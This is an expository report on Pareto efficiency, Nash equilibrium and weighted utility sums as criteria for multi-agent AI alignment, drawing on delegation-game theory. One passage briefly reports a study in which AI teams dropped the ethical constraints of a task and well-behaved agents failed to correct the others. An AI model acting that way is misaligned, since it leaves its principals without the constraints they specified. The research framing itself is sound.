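# Pareto efficiency and utility aggregation as criteria for multi-agent alignment

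## What Pareto efficiency, Nash equilibrium and total utility each measure

Multi-agent alignment is the part of AI alignment research that deals with several parties at once, whether people with different goals, AI systems acting for them, or both. A principal is a person or organisation whose interests an AI system is meant to serve. A system with one principal can be judged by that principal's wishes, but when two principals want different things, somebody has to specify what a good joint result would be. Economics offers a modest criterion called Pareto efficiency, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no feasible alternative is better for someone and worse for no one.

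Pareto efficiency is usually discussed alongside Nash equilibrium and total utility. A Nash equilibrium, which John Nash introduced around 1950, is a set of strategies, one per party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. Total utility is the sum of numbers representing how well each party does, perhaps with some parties weighted more heavily than others. It is meaningless without some account of where those numbers come from. The three ideas are easy to confuse, and the dispute over whether Pareto efficiency is a good criterion of alignment depends partly on distinguishing them.

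### Where the utility numbers come from

A lottery, in this literature, is a gamble that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that a chooser prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. If a lottery gives outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, its utility is

U = p₁U(x₁) + p₂U(x₂) + … + pₖU(xₖ).

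John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that such a function exists for anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms. Roughly, the axioms require that the person can compare any two lotteries, that their preferences never run in a circle, that mixing the same chance of a third prize into both lotteries never reverses a preference, and that no prize is infinitely better or worse than another.

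Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show how to build a utility scale. For example, a person might like bananas most, coconuts least, and strawberries somewhere in between. A banana has utility 1 and a coconut has utility 0. The person chooses between a strawberry for certain and a gamble that yields either a banana or a coconut, and the odds are adjusted until the person is indifferent between the two options. If that happens when the chance of a banana is 50%, the strawberry has utility 0.5. If it happens at 10%, the strawberry has utility 0.1. These numbers measure the person's willingness to take risks. Whether they also measure an amount of pleasure or welfare is much disputed.

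The procedure could have used 20 and 70 as endpoints instead of 0 and 1, and the person's choices would have been the same. In general, we can replace U with aU + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number. Each lottery's expected utility becomes a times its old value plus b, so the order of the lotteries does not change. Mongin and Pivato (2018) state in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that these are the only replacements that keep the formula intact. A utility function therefore has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit, much like a temperature scale.

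The zero and unit of each person's utility scale are arbitrary, which is harmless for one person but matters when two people's utilities are added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that shifting one person's zero adds the same constant to every total, so their ranking stays the same. Stretching one person's unit while leaving the other's alone can change which total is highest. Anyone who adds two people's utilities therefore has to choose a common unit, and even complete knowledge of their preferences does not supply one. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that weights and units are interchangeable here, because any weighted sum becomes a plain sum if each person's numbers are first multiplied by that person's weight. Weighting everyone equally therefore has no definite meaning until someone has fixed the units.

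### One game, four outcomes

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a game in which the three criteria select different sets of outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation devised it in early 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, to see whether people would learn to reach what is now called the Nash equilibrium. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners, who can each cooperate with the other by keeping quiet or defect by confessing. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. If both defect, each gets 1.

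| Outcome | Payoffs (player 1, player 2) | Nash equilibrium | Pareto-efficient | Plain sum | Weight on player 1 at which the weighted sum is highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | no | yes | 6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Only player 1 defects | 5, 0 | no | yes | 5 | 0.6 or more |
| Only player 2 defects | 0, 5 | no | yes | 5 | 0.4 or less |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | yes | no | 2 | none |

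Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, since a player who switches to cooperation there drops from 1 to 0. From mutual cooperation, either player can move from 3 to 5 by defecting alone. If only one player defects, the other can move from 0 to 1 by defecting too. Randomising adds no other equilibrium, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. A player needs to know only their own payoffs to see that defecting is better.

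Pareto efficiency gives almost the reverse list. Mutual defection is inefficient because both players do better under mutual cooperation, but all the other outcomes are efficient. Even the outcome where player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets 0 is efficient, because player 1 cannot get 5 any other way, so any change would leave player 1 worse off.

The feasible set contains every combination of utilities that the players could obtain together. The table gives four, but if the players can agree to let a random draw decide the outcome, the feasible set becomes the whole four-sided region with those four points as its corners. The Pareto frontier, the set of all efficient points in the feasible set, then consists of two straight edges, one from (5, 0) to (3, 3) and the other from (3, 3) to (0, 5). Mutual cooperation is still efficient when lotteries are allowed, because tossing a coin over who exploits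 whom gives each player 2.5 on average, which is less than the 3 from cooperating.

Whether an outcome is Pareto efficient depends on which alternatives are considered feasible. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) describes two self-driving cars choosing between a motorway worth 6 and a beach road worth 2. Congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 if both take the motorway and by 2 if both take the beach road. The motorway is the better choice whatever the other car does, so both take it and each gets 3. This outcome is efficient if each car must settle on one road, because every other combination leaves at least one car worse off. It is inefficient if the cars may randomise, because a shared coin toss that sends one car each way gives both an expected 4. Even without a shared coin, both would expect 3.2 if each separately took the motorway with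 probability 0.8.

An outcome is weakly Pareto-efficient when no feasible alternative is strictly better for everyone. If the only options are (3, 3) and (3, 2), then (3, 2) is weakly efficient because player 1 gets the same payoff in both, but it is not efficient because (3, 3) gives player 2 more without making player 1 worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the same outcomes meet both definitions.

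Total utility is highest at mutual cooperation, at 6, compared with 5 when either player exploits the other and 2 at mutual defection. A weighted sum multiplies each player's utility by a fixed weight before adding. If player 1 has weight w and player 2 has weight 1 − w, mutual cooperation scores 3w + 3(1 − w), which is 3 at any weight. Player 1 exploiting player 2 scores 5w, which exceeds 3 when w is above 0.6. Player 2 exploiting player 1 scores 5(1 − w), which exceeds 3 when w is below 0.4. Mutual defection always scores 1, so it is never the highest. When w is exactly 0.6, mutual cooperation ties with exploitation by player 1 and with every lottery between the two.

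Because the unit of utility is arbitrary, multiplying all of player 2's payoffs by ten changes none of player 2's preferences. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, and the same three outcomes are still efficient. However, the totals become 33 for mutual cooperation, 5 where player 1 alone defects, 50 where player 2 alone defects and 11 for mutual defection. The highest total has moved from mutual cooperation to the outcome where player 2 exploits player 1. Someone who recommends mutual cooperation because it maximises total utility is therefore relying on a choice of units.

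Pareto efficiency is a property of outcomes. Checking it requires knowing what was feasible and what each party prefers, but not who controls which move. Nash equilibrium is a property of behaviour and does depend on who controls which move. If both players handed their decisions to a single arbitrator, mutual defection would still be inefficient, but nothing would stop the arbitrator from choosing mutual cooperation instead. Total utility ranks every pair of outcomes, which efficiency does not do. Moving from an inefficient outcome to an efficient one can even leave someone worse off. For example, (5, 0) is efficient and (1, 1) is not, but player 2 prefers (1, 1). An outcome that maximises the sum of utilities under positive weights is always efficient, though the converse requires further conditions.

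### Unanimity as a rule for group preferences

Economists also name a requirement on group rankings after Pareto, called the Pareto condition here. A group's preferences must match its members' whenever the members all agree. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version, if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, the group must rank it at least as high, and if it is also better for someone, the group must rank it higher.

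The Pareto condition constrains a group ranking very little in the prisoner's dilemma. The four outcomes form six pairs, and the players agree about only one, since both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The condition leaves the order of the other five pairs open. Satisfying it also does not guarantee an efficient result. Two players might sincerely endorse a ranking with mutual cooperation at the top and still both defect, because each acts alone. An efficient result can also come from a ranking that violates the condition. Suppose an arbitrator ranks player 1's exploitation of player 2 first, mutual defection second and mutual cooperation third. This ranking violates the condition, but the arbitrator would still pick (5, 0), which is efficient.

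One can apply the Pareto condition ex ante, to people's expectations before uncertainty is resolved, or ex post, to the results. Mongin and Pivato explain that a society can respect unanimity in both senses as long as everyone uses the same probabilities. When people's probabilities differ, the two demands can conflict.

### What "criterion of alignment" can mean

A researcher who proposes Pareto efficiency as a criterion for alignment may mean any of three things, and an argument for one does not necessarily support the others.

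Pareto efficiency may be used to test what many AI systems jointly bring about for their principals. Sourbut and colleagues model this with games in which each principal hands all decisions to one AI agent. They measure the shortfall in total utility as a share of the range between everyone getting their best result and everyone getting their worst. They prove that even when every agent has exactly its principal's preferences and responds perfectly to the others, the loss at the only equilibrium can come arbitrarily close to the whole range. In the prisoner's dilemma above, it is 40%. They also prove that agents which share their principals' preferences and cooperate perfectly reach a result that is efficient for the principals. That result may not have the highest total utility for the principals, because the agents' utilities may implicitly weight the parties differently. Efficiency is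 therefore worth achieving, but it doesn't settle how the gains are divided.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) provides experimental evidence that good behaviour in single AI systems does not carry over to groups of them. The study compared AI teams with single agents on 12 tasks in two settings, an AI consultancy and an AI software team. The teams met business goals better than single agents but were worse at following the ethical specifications their models are trained to follow. Agents working on a narrow piece of a task dropped constraints that applied to the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. These results support testing the group as well as its members. They do not measure Pareto efficiency, because the study scored conduct against specifications and did not examine whether another outcome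 would have suited every principal better.

Efficiency can also serve as a constraint on one AI system that works for several people. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) considers principals who jointly build or buy such a system and must agree on its policy, a rule for how to act after any history of observations. The paper defines a policy as Pareto-optimal if any other policy that raises one principal's expected utility lowers another's. Each expectation uses that principal's own beliefs, so the standard is ex ante. There is no longer a game between rival agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, a single system choosing both moves has no reason to end at (1, 1), but it still has to choose among the efficient outcomes.

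A recent version of the constraint applies to reward models, which are trained to score responses so that developers can steer a language model towards better ones. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as voters, and require that if every principle favours one response over another, that response gets the higher reward. They call this Pareto optimality. In this report it is the Pareto condition, because it governs how the reward model ranks responses, whichever one the language model produces.

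Finally, efficiency may be part of the description of a well-formed group agent, meaning a group whose choices can be described as those of a single agent with one utility function and one set of beliefs. The online essay *Total utilitarianism is fine* distinguishes two things people might mean when they call a joint action the action of such a "super-agent". They might mean that it maximises a positively weighted sum of the members' utilities, or only that no other joint action would have been better for all of them. Mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma meets neither condition.

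The readings diverge for a committee that changes course only by unanimous consent. *Why Subagents?* gives the example of a committee choosing pizza toppings, where one member cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms. Nobody can exploit the committee and it wastes nothing, but it has no preference, even a hidden one, between a pepperoni pizza and a mushroom pizza, so it keeps whichever it has. The essay argues similarly, as the later *Why Not Subagents?* sums up, that nobody can exploit a market of utility-maximising traders, even though the market does not itself maximise a utility function. If such a committee chose among the four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma, it would move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation and stay there. It would not move from either exploitative outcome, because the exploiter would veto every change. The committee always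 ends at an efficient outcome, but which one depends on where it started. No fixed weighted sum describes that behaviour, since the weight on player 1 would have to be both at least 0.6 and at most 0.4.

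## When maximising a weighted sum finds the Pareto-efficient outcomes

In the prisoner's dilemma, the outcomes that maximise some weighted sum are exactly the efficient ones. In any problem, an outcome that maximises a sum with strictly positive weights is always efficient. Whether the converse holds, so that every efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum, depends on the shape of the feasible set. Even when the shape is right, a few efficient outcomes may maximise a weighted sum only if some weights are zero.

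### Why a maximum is efficient

One outcome dominates another when it is better for someone and worse for no one. Give every party i a weight wᵢ above zero, and let x be a feasible outcome with the highest value of w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ. The proof that x is efficient takes two lines:

1. If some feasible y dominated x, every term wᵢuᵢ would be at least as large at y as at x, and at least one term would be larger.
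2. The weighted sum would then be higher at y than at x, which contradicts the choice of x.

The proof holds for any number of options, finite or infinite, with or without lotteries, and for any units of utility each party uses. An arbitrator who can find the option with the highest weighted sum and carry it out doesn't need to check separately that it is efficient.

### The converse and convexity

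A graph with person 1's utility on the horizontal axis and person 2's on the vertical shows when the converse holds. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the ratio of the weights determines its slope. Maximising the sum means pushing that line outwards as far as possible while it still touches the feasible set. So an efficient point maximises some weighted sum if a straight line can pass through it with the whole feasible set on the inner side. With three people the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane.

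Such a hyperplane exists at every efficient point if the feasible set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. The economics lecture slides *Pareto Optimality and Planner's Problem* (2018) give the following proof.

1. Take an efficient point v. Enlarge the feasible set by adding every point that some feasible point dominates. The frontier stays the same.
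2. Form a second set from v and all points that are at least as good as v for everyone. The two sets share only v, because any other shared point would mean that something feasible dominates v.
3. Both sets are convex. By a theorem of Hermann Minkowski, a hyperplane separates two convex sets that touch in this way. Its equation supplies one weight per person, not all zero, such that no point of the first set has a higher weighted sum than any point of the second.
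4. Since v belongs to the second set, no feasible point has a higher weighted sum than v.
5. None of the weights is negative. Adding one unit to person 1's utility at v gives another point of the second set, and its weighted sum cannot be lower than v's, so person 1's weight is at least zero. The same goes for everyone else.

Step 5 allows some weights to be zero, which causes problems later. The weights can also differ from one efficient point to the next, so the result does not show that a group must rank all lotteries by one fixed weighted sum. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi addresses that claim, and it concerns preferences rather than points.

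Lotteries are the simplest way to get a convex set, because they fill in the segment between any two options. *Proof of fungibility theorem*, a mathematical note on the forum LessWrong, requires that, for any two options and any probability, some third option gives every party exactly the corresponding weighted average of the two options' utilities. The note's proof covers only a finite number of parties and does not guarantee that an efficient outcome exists. There would be none if everybody could always get a little more, but this cannot happen when the set of utilities is closed and bounded.

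Diminishing returns can make the set convex without lotteries. If people are dividing goods and each additional unit is worth no more to them than the one before, averaging two divisions gives each person at least the average of their utilities from the two. Step 1 adds the dominated points because a convex set must contain the exact average of any two of its points, and there may be a division that does better than this average but none that matches it exactly.

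### An efficient option that no weights select

Suppose two people have only three options, worth (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.5, 1.5), and no way of randomising. The third is efficient, because moving to either of the others would leave one person 1.5 worse off. With weight w on person 1 and 1 − w on person 2, the options score 4w, 4(1 − w) and 1.5. At least one of the first two scores is 2 or more, so the third option never has the highest weighted sum. Textbooks on optimisation call such options unsupported, and the lecture notes *Decision Methods and Models* point out that the weighted-sum method finds only supported ones. *Total utilitarianism is fine* describes them as lying in a dip in the frontier, where any line through the point cuts into the feasible set. The same limit applies when developers train an AI system on several reward scores added with fixed weights.

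Suppose the two people can toss a coin between the first two options. Each then expects 2, which is more than 1.5, so the third option is no longer efficient. Allowing lotteries therefore takes the third option off the Pareto frontier rather than helping a weighted sum find it. Because these are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, the 2 already includes each person's attitude to risk, so both prefer the toss to a certain 1.5. After the coin lands, however, one has 4 and the other has 0. Someone who prefers (1.5, 1.5) for that reason is judging ex post, and for them the convex set wrongly describes what is available.

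When the parties are separate agents, whether they can use lotteries is a practical question, because the coin in the example has to be shared. The two self-driving cars choosing between a motorway and a beach road can expect 4 each from a shared coin toss, but the best equal result is 3.2 each if they randomise separately. No other pair of separate probabilities dominates 3.2 each, so that outcome is efficient. No weights select it, though, because sending one car to each road gives (6, 2) or (2, 6), and at any weights one of these has a weighted average of at least 4. Agents without a common signal can therefore have an efficient outcome that no weighted sum selects, even though each agent can randomise.

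Maximising one person's utility while guaranteeing everyone else a stated minimum is another way to search the frontier, and it does not need convexity. In the three-option example, the middle option is the best for person 1 that leaves person 2 with at least 1.5. *Pareto Optimality and Planner's Problem* states that in an economy where people trade goods, with continuous utilities that rise with every good, an allocation is efficient exactly when it solves a problem of this kind for some choice of minimums. In general, a dominated option can tie for the maximum, so one has to break ties in favour of the other people.

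### What goes wrong with zero weights

*Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the feasible set is convex but maximising a weighted sum still doesn't find exactly the Pareto-efficient outcomes. Two people share one unit of each of two divisible goods, which we can call juice and bread. Person 1's utility is the amount of juice they get. Person 2's utility is the amount of bread they get plus the square root of their amount of juice. An efficient division gives person 2 all the bread, since person 1 gets no utility from it. If person 1 gets a share *a* of the juice, the utilities are *a* and 1 + √(1 − *a*), so the frontier is a curve from (0, 2) to (1, 1).

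If person 1 has weight 1 and person 2 has weight 0, any division that gives person 1 all the juice maximises the weighted sum, however the bread is divided. Giving person 1 the bread as well yields utilities (1, 0), while giving it to person 2 yields (1, 1). These divisions tie, so maximising a sum with a zero weight can select a Pareto-dominated outcome.

Banning zero weights rules out (1, 0), but it also rules out (1, 1). With equal weights, the best division gives person 1 three quarters of the juice, for utilities of (0.75, 1.5). With weights of ten to one in person 1's favour, the utilities are (0.9975, 1.05). Higher ratios bring the result arbitrarily close to (1, 1) but never reach it. The first drops of juice are worth so much to person 2, relative to their size, that person 2 gets some juice under any positive weight.

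For a closed and convex feasible set, the relationship between efficiency and weighted sums is a chain in which each collection of points contains the one before:

maxima with all weights positive ⊆ efficient points ⊆ limits of maxima with all weights positive ⊆ maxima with weights of zero or more.

Menahem Yaari showed in 1981 that the last collection consists of exactly the weakly efficient points, as Che and colleagues note. The wasteful division (1, 0) belongs to it because no alternative is strictly better for person 1.

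In 1953, Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell proved a theorem that Woo and Goodrich (2003) state for closed and bounded convex sets in *Maximal Points of Convex Sets in Locally Convex Topological Vector Spaces*. Every efficient point in such a set has maxima with strictly positive weights arbitrarily close to it. With two people, the efficient points are exactly the limits of these positive-weight maxima. If such a limit were dominated, it would be because one person, say person 2, could have more while person 1 stayed at their highest possible utility. Every efficient point would then have to give person 2 at least that larger amount, so no sequence of efficient points could approach the limit.

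With three people, a limit of positive-weight maxima need not be Pareto efficient. Che and colleagues show this with a tilted cone adapted from the 1953 paper. One version contains an arc of the unit circle from K = (0, 1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6, 0), the separate point V = (0, 1, 1), and all mixtures of these. The point (0.28, 0.96, 0) on the arc maximises the sum with weights 0.28, 0.96 and 0.02. Its weighted sum is 1, compared with 0.98 for V and less than 1 for every other point on the arc. Points on the arc closer to K also maximise positively weighted sums, with smaller weights on persons 1 and 3. K is therefore a limit of positive-weight maxima, but V dominates it because V gives person 3 one more unit and the same amount to the others.

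### Weighing in rounds

Che and colleagues identify exactly the efficient outcomes by maximising more than once. They prove that if the feasible set is closed and convex, an outcome is efficient if and only if it remains after some finite series of rounds. Each round maximises a weighted sum among the outcomes that tied for first in the round before. Weights may be zero in the early rounds, but all must be positive in the last. The number of rounds never needs to exceed the number of people. In the juice example, weights of 1 and 0 leave all the divisions that give person 1 the juice, and a second round with equal weights picks (1, 1) from among them.

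An extension of the two-line argument shows that every surviving outcome is efficient. If y dominated a surviving outcome x, y would score at least as well as x in every round, so it would also reach the last one. Everyone has a positive weight in that round, so y would score strictly higher than x and eliminate it.

The opposite direction is harder to prove. An efficient point may lie on a flat side, an edge or a corner of the feasible set, and geometers already knew that repeated maximisation can isolate any of these, though possibly with negative weights. Che and colleagues remove a negative weight by adding a large multiple of the previous round's weights to the current ones. The remaining outcomes all tie on the previous round's weights, so the addition does not change which of them maximise the sum. The last step is to show that nobody with a zero weight in the previous round can get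 a negative one in the next.

Che, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *“Near” weighted utilitarian characterizations of Pareto optima*, also state the result in a single round, using infinitesimal weights, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. In the juice example, person 2 would have an infinitesimal weight. That is enough to keep the bread from going to waste, but no benefit to person 2, however large, would justify taking a drop of juice from person 1. Some efficient points are therefore optimal only if some people get this extreme priority over others, which is a reason not to treat every efficient point as a reasonable compromise.

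Institutions use such priorities in serial dictatorship, where people choose one after another from whatever is left. Che and colleagues mention its use for school places and housing. At Columbia University, groups of students choose a suite of rooms together when their turn comes. The theorem also covers priorities more general than a queue. In one three-person example, the first round gives persons 1 and 2 equal weight and person 3 none. The second round has to weight all three, at 2, 1 and 1, because giving weight only to person 3 would select a different point.

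None of this is necessary when there is a finite list of outcomes and the parties can use any lottery over them. The feasible set then has flat sides and sharp corners, so its frontier cannot become steeper without limit, as the frontier does near (1, 1) in the juice example. *Supplement to "'Near' Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima"* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2024) shows that every efficient point of such a set maximises some weighted sum with strictly positive weights. This is why, in the prisoner's dilemma, positive weights can select even the outcomes where one player exploits the other. In small games with a shared random device, an outcome is therefore efficient exactly when it maximises some weighted sum with positive weights.

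### Dividing a cake

Even where maximising weighted sums can find every efficient point, it can be a poor way to choose among them. Suppose two people divide a cake and each person's utility equals their share. The frontier is the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and every division that uses the whole cake is efficient. At equal weights, all of these divisions have a sum of 1, so maximising the sum does not favour an even split over giving everything to one person. At unequal weights, even 51:49, it gives the whole cake to the person with the higher weight.

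Now suppose instead that each person's utility is the square root of their share, so that the first slice is worth more than the last. The frontier becomes a quarter of a circle. If person 1 gets share s, the weighted sum is w₁√s + w₂√(1 − s). It is highest where moving a crumb from one plate to the other makes no difference, which means

w₁ / (2√s) = w₂ / (2√(1 − s)), and therefore s / (1 − s) = (w₁ / w₂)².

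Equal weights now give each person half. Weights of 2:1 give shares of 4:1, because the ratio of the shares is the square of the ratio of the weights.

| Weights (person 1 : person 2) | Utility equals share | Utility is square root of share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | every division ties | 50% and 50% |
| 2 : 1 | 100% and 0% | 80% and 20% |
| 10 : 1 | 100% and 0% | about 99% and 1% |
| 1 : 0 | 100% and 0% | 100% and 0% |

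With square-root utilities, giving person 1 everything is efficient but needs a zero weight on person 2. Maximising with that zero weight still gives an efficient outcome, because both people want cake and none can go to waste. Che and colleagues prove more generally that when people divide goods, returns never increase, and everyone always wants more of every good, the efficient outcomes are exactly those that maximise a weighted sum with weights of zero or more.

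Critics of total utility often use the example of dividing a cake between people whose utility is linear in their share. *Total utilitarianism is fine* discusses a version in which Alice gets 1 unit of utility from each kilogram of a good and Bob gets 2. The critics object that a weighted sum can only give everything to Alice, give everything to Bob or declare a tie. The essay replies that people usually have diminishing returns, so the frontier usually curves. It adds that linear utility is itself a strong claim about the two people. Someone whose utility equals their share is indifferent between half a cake for certain and a coin toss for the whole of it, so they don't prefer the safety of an equal split. This is a good reply about each person's own attitude to risk, but it doesn't answer a critic who cares about equality between people for its own sake.

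### Why transferable money makes the frontier flat

A straight frontier also arises when the parties can pay each other. The University of Chicago lecture slides *Pareto Concepts* (2019) treat a policy as an action a together with a set of payments tᵢ that add up to zero. Each person's utility is

Uᵢ = vᵢ(a) + tᵢ,

where vᵢ(a) is what the action is worth to them in money. Economists call preferences of this form quasi-linear. Adding everyone's utility makes the payments cancel, which leaves the total surplus v₁(a) + … + vₙ(a).

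A policy is efficient exactly when its action maximises total surplus. If the action does not, the group can switch to one that does, compensate everyone who loses by the switch, and still have money left to make someone better off. The original policy was therefore inefficient, whatever payments it included. Once the surplus is as high as possible, any change can only redistribute or shrink it, so nobody can gain unless someone else loses. With two people and a highest surplus of S, the frontier is the line U₁ + U₂ = S, and payments between them move the outcome along it.

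In the slides' trade policy example, free trade is worth 12 to the owners of capital and 2 to workers, while protection is worth 4 to the owners and 9 to workers. Both policies are efficient if the groups can't pay each other. If they can, only free trade is efficient, because its total surplus is 14 and protection's is 13. For example, if the owners pay the workers 7.5 under free trade, the owners end up with 4.5 and the workers with 9.5, so both do better than under protection. If the country adopts free trade without the payment, workers drop from 9 to 2.

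The online essay *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* gives a more extreme example. Alice and Bob are splitting 100 tokens, each of which Alice can exchange for a cent and Bob for $10 million. If they can divide only the tokens, every split is efficient, including 50 each, which leaves Alice with 50 cents and Bob with $500 million. If Bob can also pay Alice, the only efficient arrangements are those in which he takes all the tokens. For example, he could pay her $1 million for her half and keep $999 million.

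When money is the unit, only equal weights work. At weights of 2:1, each dollar that moves from person 2 to person 1 raises the weighted sum by a dollar, so the sum keeps rising until person 2 runs out of money. At equal weights, the sum determines the action but not the payments. This gives "maximise the total" a definite meaning without comparing people's happiness, but only under demanding conditions. *Pareto Concepts* lists reasons the payments may not happen: they may be expensive to collect, nobody may know who the losers are, the payments may distort behaviour, or the losers may lack political power. An extra dollar may also be worth more to one party than to another. The frontier then generally curves, and the best action may depend on how the parties divide the money.

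### What a weight measures

The ratio of the weights that select an efficient point reflects the rate at which one party's utility converts into the other's along the frontier. With square-root utilities and the cake split 80:20, the two people have utilities of about 0.89 and 0.45. Near that point, each small amount of utility that person 1 gives up provides about twice as much to person 2. Weights of 2:1 select the point because they leave the weighted sum roughly unchanged by such an exchange. At an even split, the rate is one for one and the weights are equal. At a corner, such as mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the rate differs on the two sides, so a range of weights selects the point. On one side, player 1 gives up 2 for player 2 to gain 3, and on the other, player 1 gives up 3 for player 2 to gain 2.

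Economists often infer the weights from observed outcomes in this way. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare does it for households that share risk within Indian villages. Average consumption rises from the landless to the large landowners, and if the sharing is efficient, the households that consume more have higher weights. The weights describe this inequality but don't justify it.

The blog post *Money Metric Welfare and "Economic Efficiency"* observes that the state of affairs with the largest total gains in money also maximises a weighted sum of people's happiness, in which each person's weight is the inverse of the extra happiness they would get from one more cent. If happiness rises with the logarithm of wealth, a person with a hundred times as much money as another gets a hundred times the weight. The post says this has "no moral appeal", although the resulting state is efficient.

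Anyone who wants the weights to express how much each party matters must choose them, and the units of utility, before looking at the frontier, and then accept the resulting division. With weights of 2:1 in favour of person 1, that person gets four fifths of the cake if both people have square-root utilities and all of it if both have linear ones.

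## The case for Pareto efficiency as a test of alignment among many agents

People who favour Pareto efficiency as a test of alignment point out that it doesn't require choosing weights for how much each principal counts, which principals with opposed interests may never agree on. They argue that AI systems can each serve their own principal faithfully and still produce a result that every principal would reject. Principals therefore need a standard for the joint result as well as for each system, and efficiency is the least they could all agree to demand.

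*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that an individual can conform perfectly to a specification of good behaviour and still take part in harmful collective dynamics. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) gives the example of AI agents that negotiate airspace permissions, routes and supplies for delivering aid, acting for different governments. All the agents want the aid to arrive, but each government wants its own citizens to come first. If every agent holds out for its own government's terms and the aircraft stay on the ground, every government is worse off than it would have been under a compromise.

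### A demand every principal can accept

If an outcome is inefficient, some alternative is better for at least one principal and worse for none, so no principal who judges by their own utility has a reason to veto the switch. If the alternative is better for everyone, each principal has a reason to ask for it. A principal's utility function can include concern for fairness or for other people.

People who disagree about how to divide the gains can still agree that an outcome should be Pareto efficient. Two people who maximise weighted sums of the players' utilities, with different positive weights, might disagree about whether player 1 or player 2 deserves more in the prisoner's dilemma, but both would reject mutual defection.

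Pareto efficiency can also be tested without a common unit of utility, which matters more for software than for people. Sourbut and colleagues note that "welfare" in the everyday sense may not mean anything for an artificial agent, so a sum of several agents' welfare is hard to interpret. They suggest describing cooperation as mutual gains instead. If every agent has the same preferences as its principal, the same outcomes are efficient for the agents and for the principals.

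The agreement has a limit. In the prisoner's dilemma, player 2 can accept a rule against leaving mutual gains unclaimed, but not a rule that permits every efficient outcome, because that would let player 1 exploit them. Critics who find the test too weak start from this point.

### Delegation games

The delegation game is the fullest formal version of the argument. In this model, each principal hands all decisions to one AI agent, and the agents' moves determine separate payoffs for the agents and the principals. Sourbut and colleagues distinguish failures of control, where an agent does not act as its principal would want, from failures of cooperation, where the agents do not work well together. Either kind can come from preferences or from lack of skill, which gives four measures, each running from 0 to 1.

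| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Control (one agent and its principal) | How closely the agent's preferences match its principal's | How close the agent comes to its best reply to the others |
| Cooperation (all the agents) | How closely the agents' preferences match one another | How far the agents improve on their worst equilibrium |

Shifting each utility function and dividing it by its size removes its arbitrary zero and unit, so an agent's preferences can be compared with its principal's. Individual alignment is 1 minus half the distance between the two normalized functions. It is 1 when the preferences are identical and 0 when they are exactly opposite.

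Individual capability is the share of the available range that an agent obtains for itself, holding the other agents' behaviour fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent facing a defector gets a payoff of 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so defecting scores 1 and cooperating scores 0. For fully rational agents, collective capability is the share they close of the gap between the total payoff in the worst equilibrium and the highest possible total. Mutual defection scores 0 and mutual cooperation scores 1. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the four measures are independent. With any three held fixed, the fourth can take any value from 0 to 1, depending on the game, so better control does not automatically bring better cooperation.

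Their worked example returns to the two self-driving cars, but now the passengers' preferences differ from the cars'.

| Car 1 takes | Car 2 takes | Utilities of the cars | Utilities of the passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| motorway | motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| motorway | beach road | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| beach road | motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| beach road | beach road | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Both cars take the motorway, as before, and the passengers get 2 and 3. If car 1 took the beach road, they would get 4 and 6, which is the best result for each of them, so the passengers have no conflict. The loss comes from a control problem, mainly with car 1, whose alignment with its passenger is only 1/3, compared with 5/6 for car 2.

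The second row shows why the test has to use the principals' utilities. Sending car 1 to the motorway and car 2 to the beach road is efficient for the cars, but the passengers get 3 each when they could have had 4 and 6. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) builds this requirement into a definition of efficiency for economies with AI delegates. It traces each delegate, even through a long chain of delegation, back to the principal whose welfare counts, and treats the gap between the delegate's objective and that welfare as a loss.

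### How much the principals can lose

The principals' welfare regret is the highest average utility they could have had minus the average they get. Sourbut and colleagues prove that, with n principals,

regret ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r\*[(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − CC)(w\* − w₀)] + R.

The first term is the loss caused by misaligned agents. IAᵢ is agent i's alignment with its principal, m̂ᵢ is the size of that principal's utility function, and K is a constant that depends on the distance measure. The square brackets contain the agents' own losses. The agents' average utility is w\* at best, w₀ in the worst equilibrium, and wₑ in the worst outcome that their individual mistakes allow. CC is their collective capability, and r\* converts the agents' units into the principals'.

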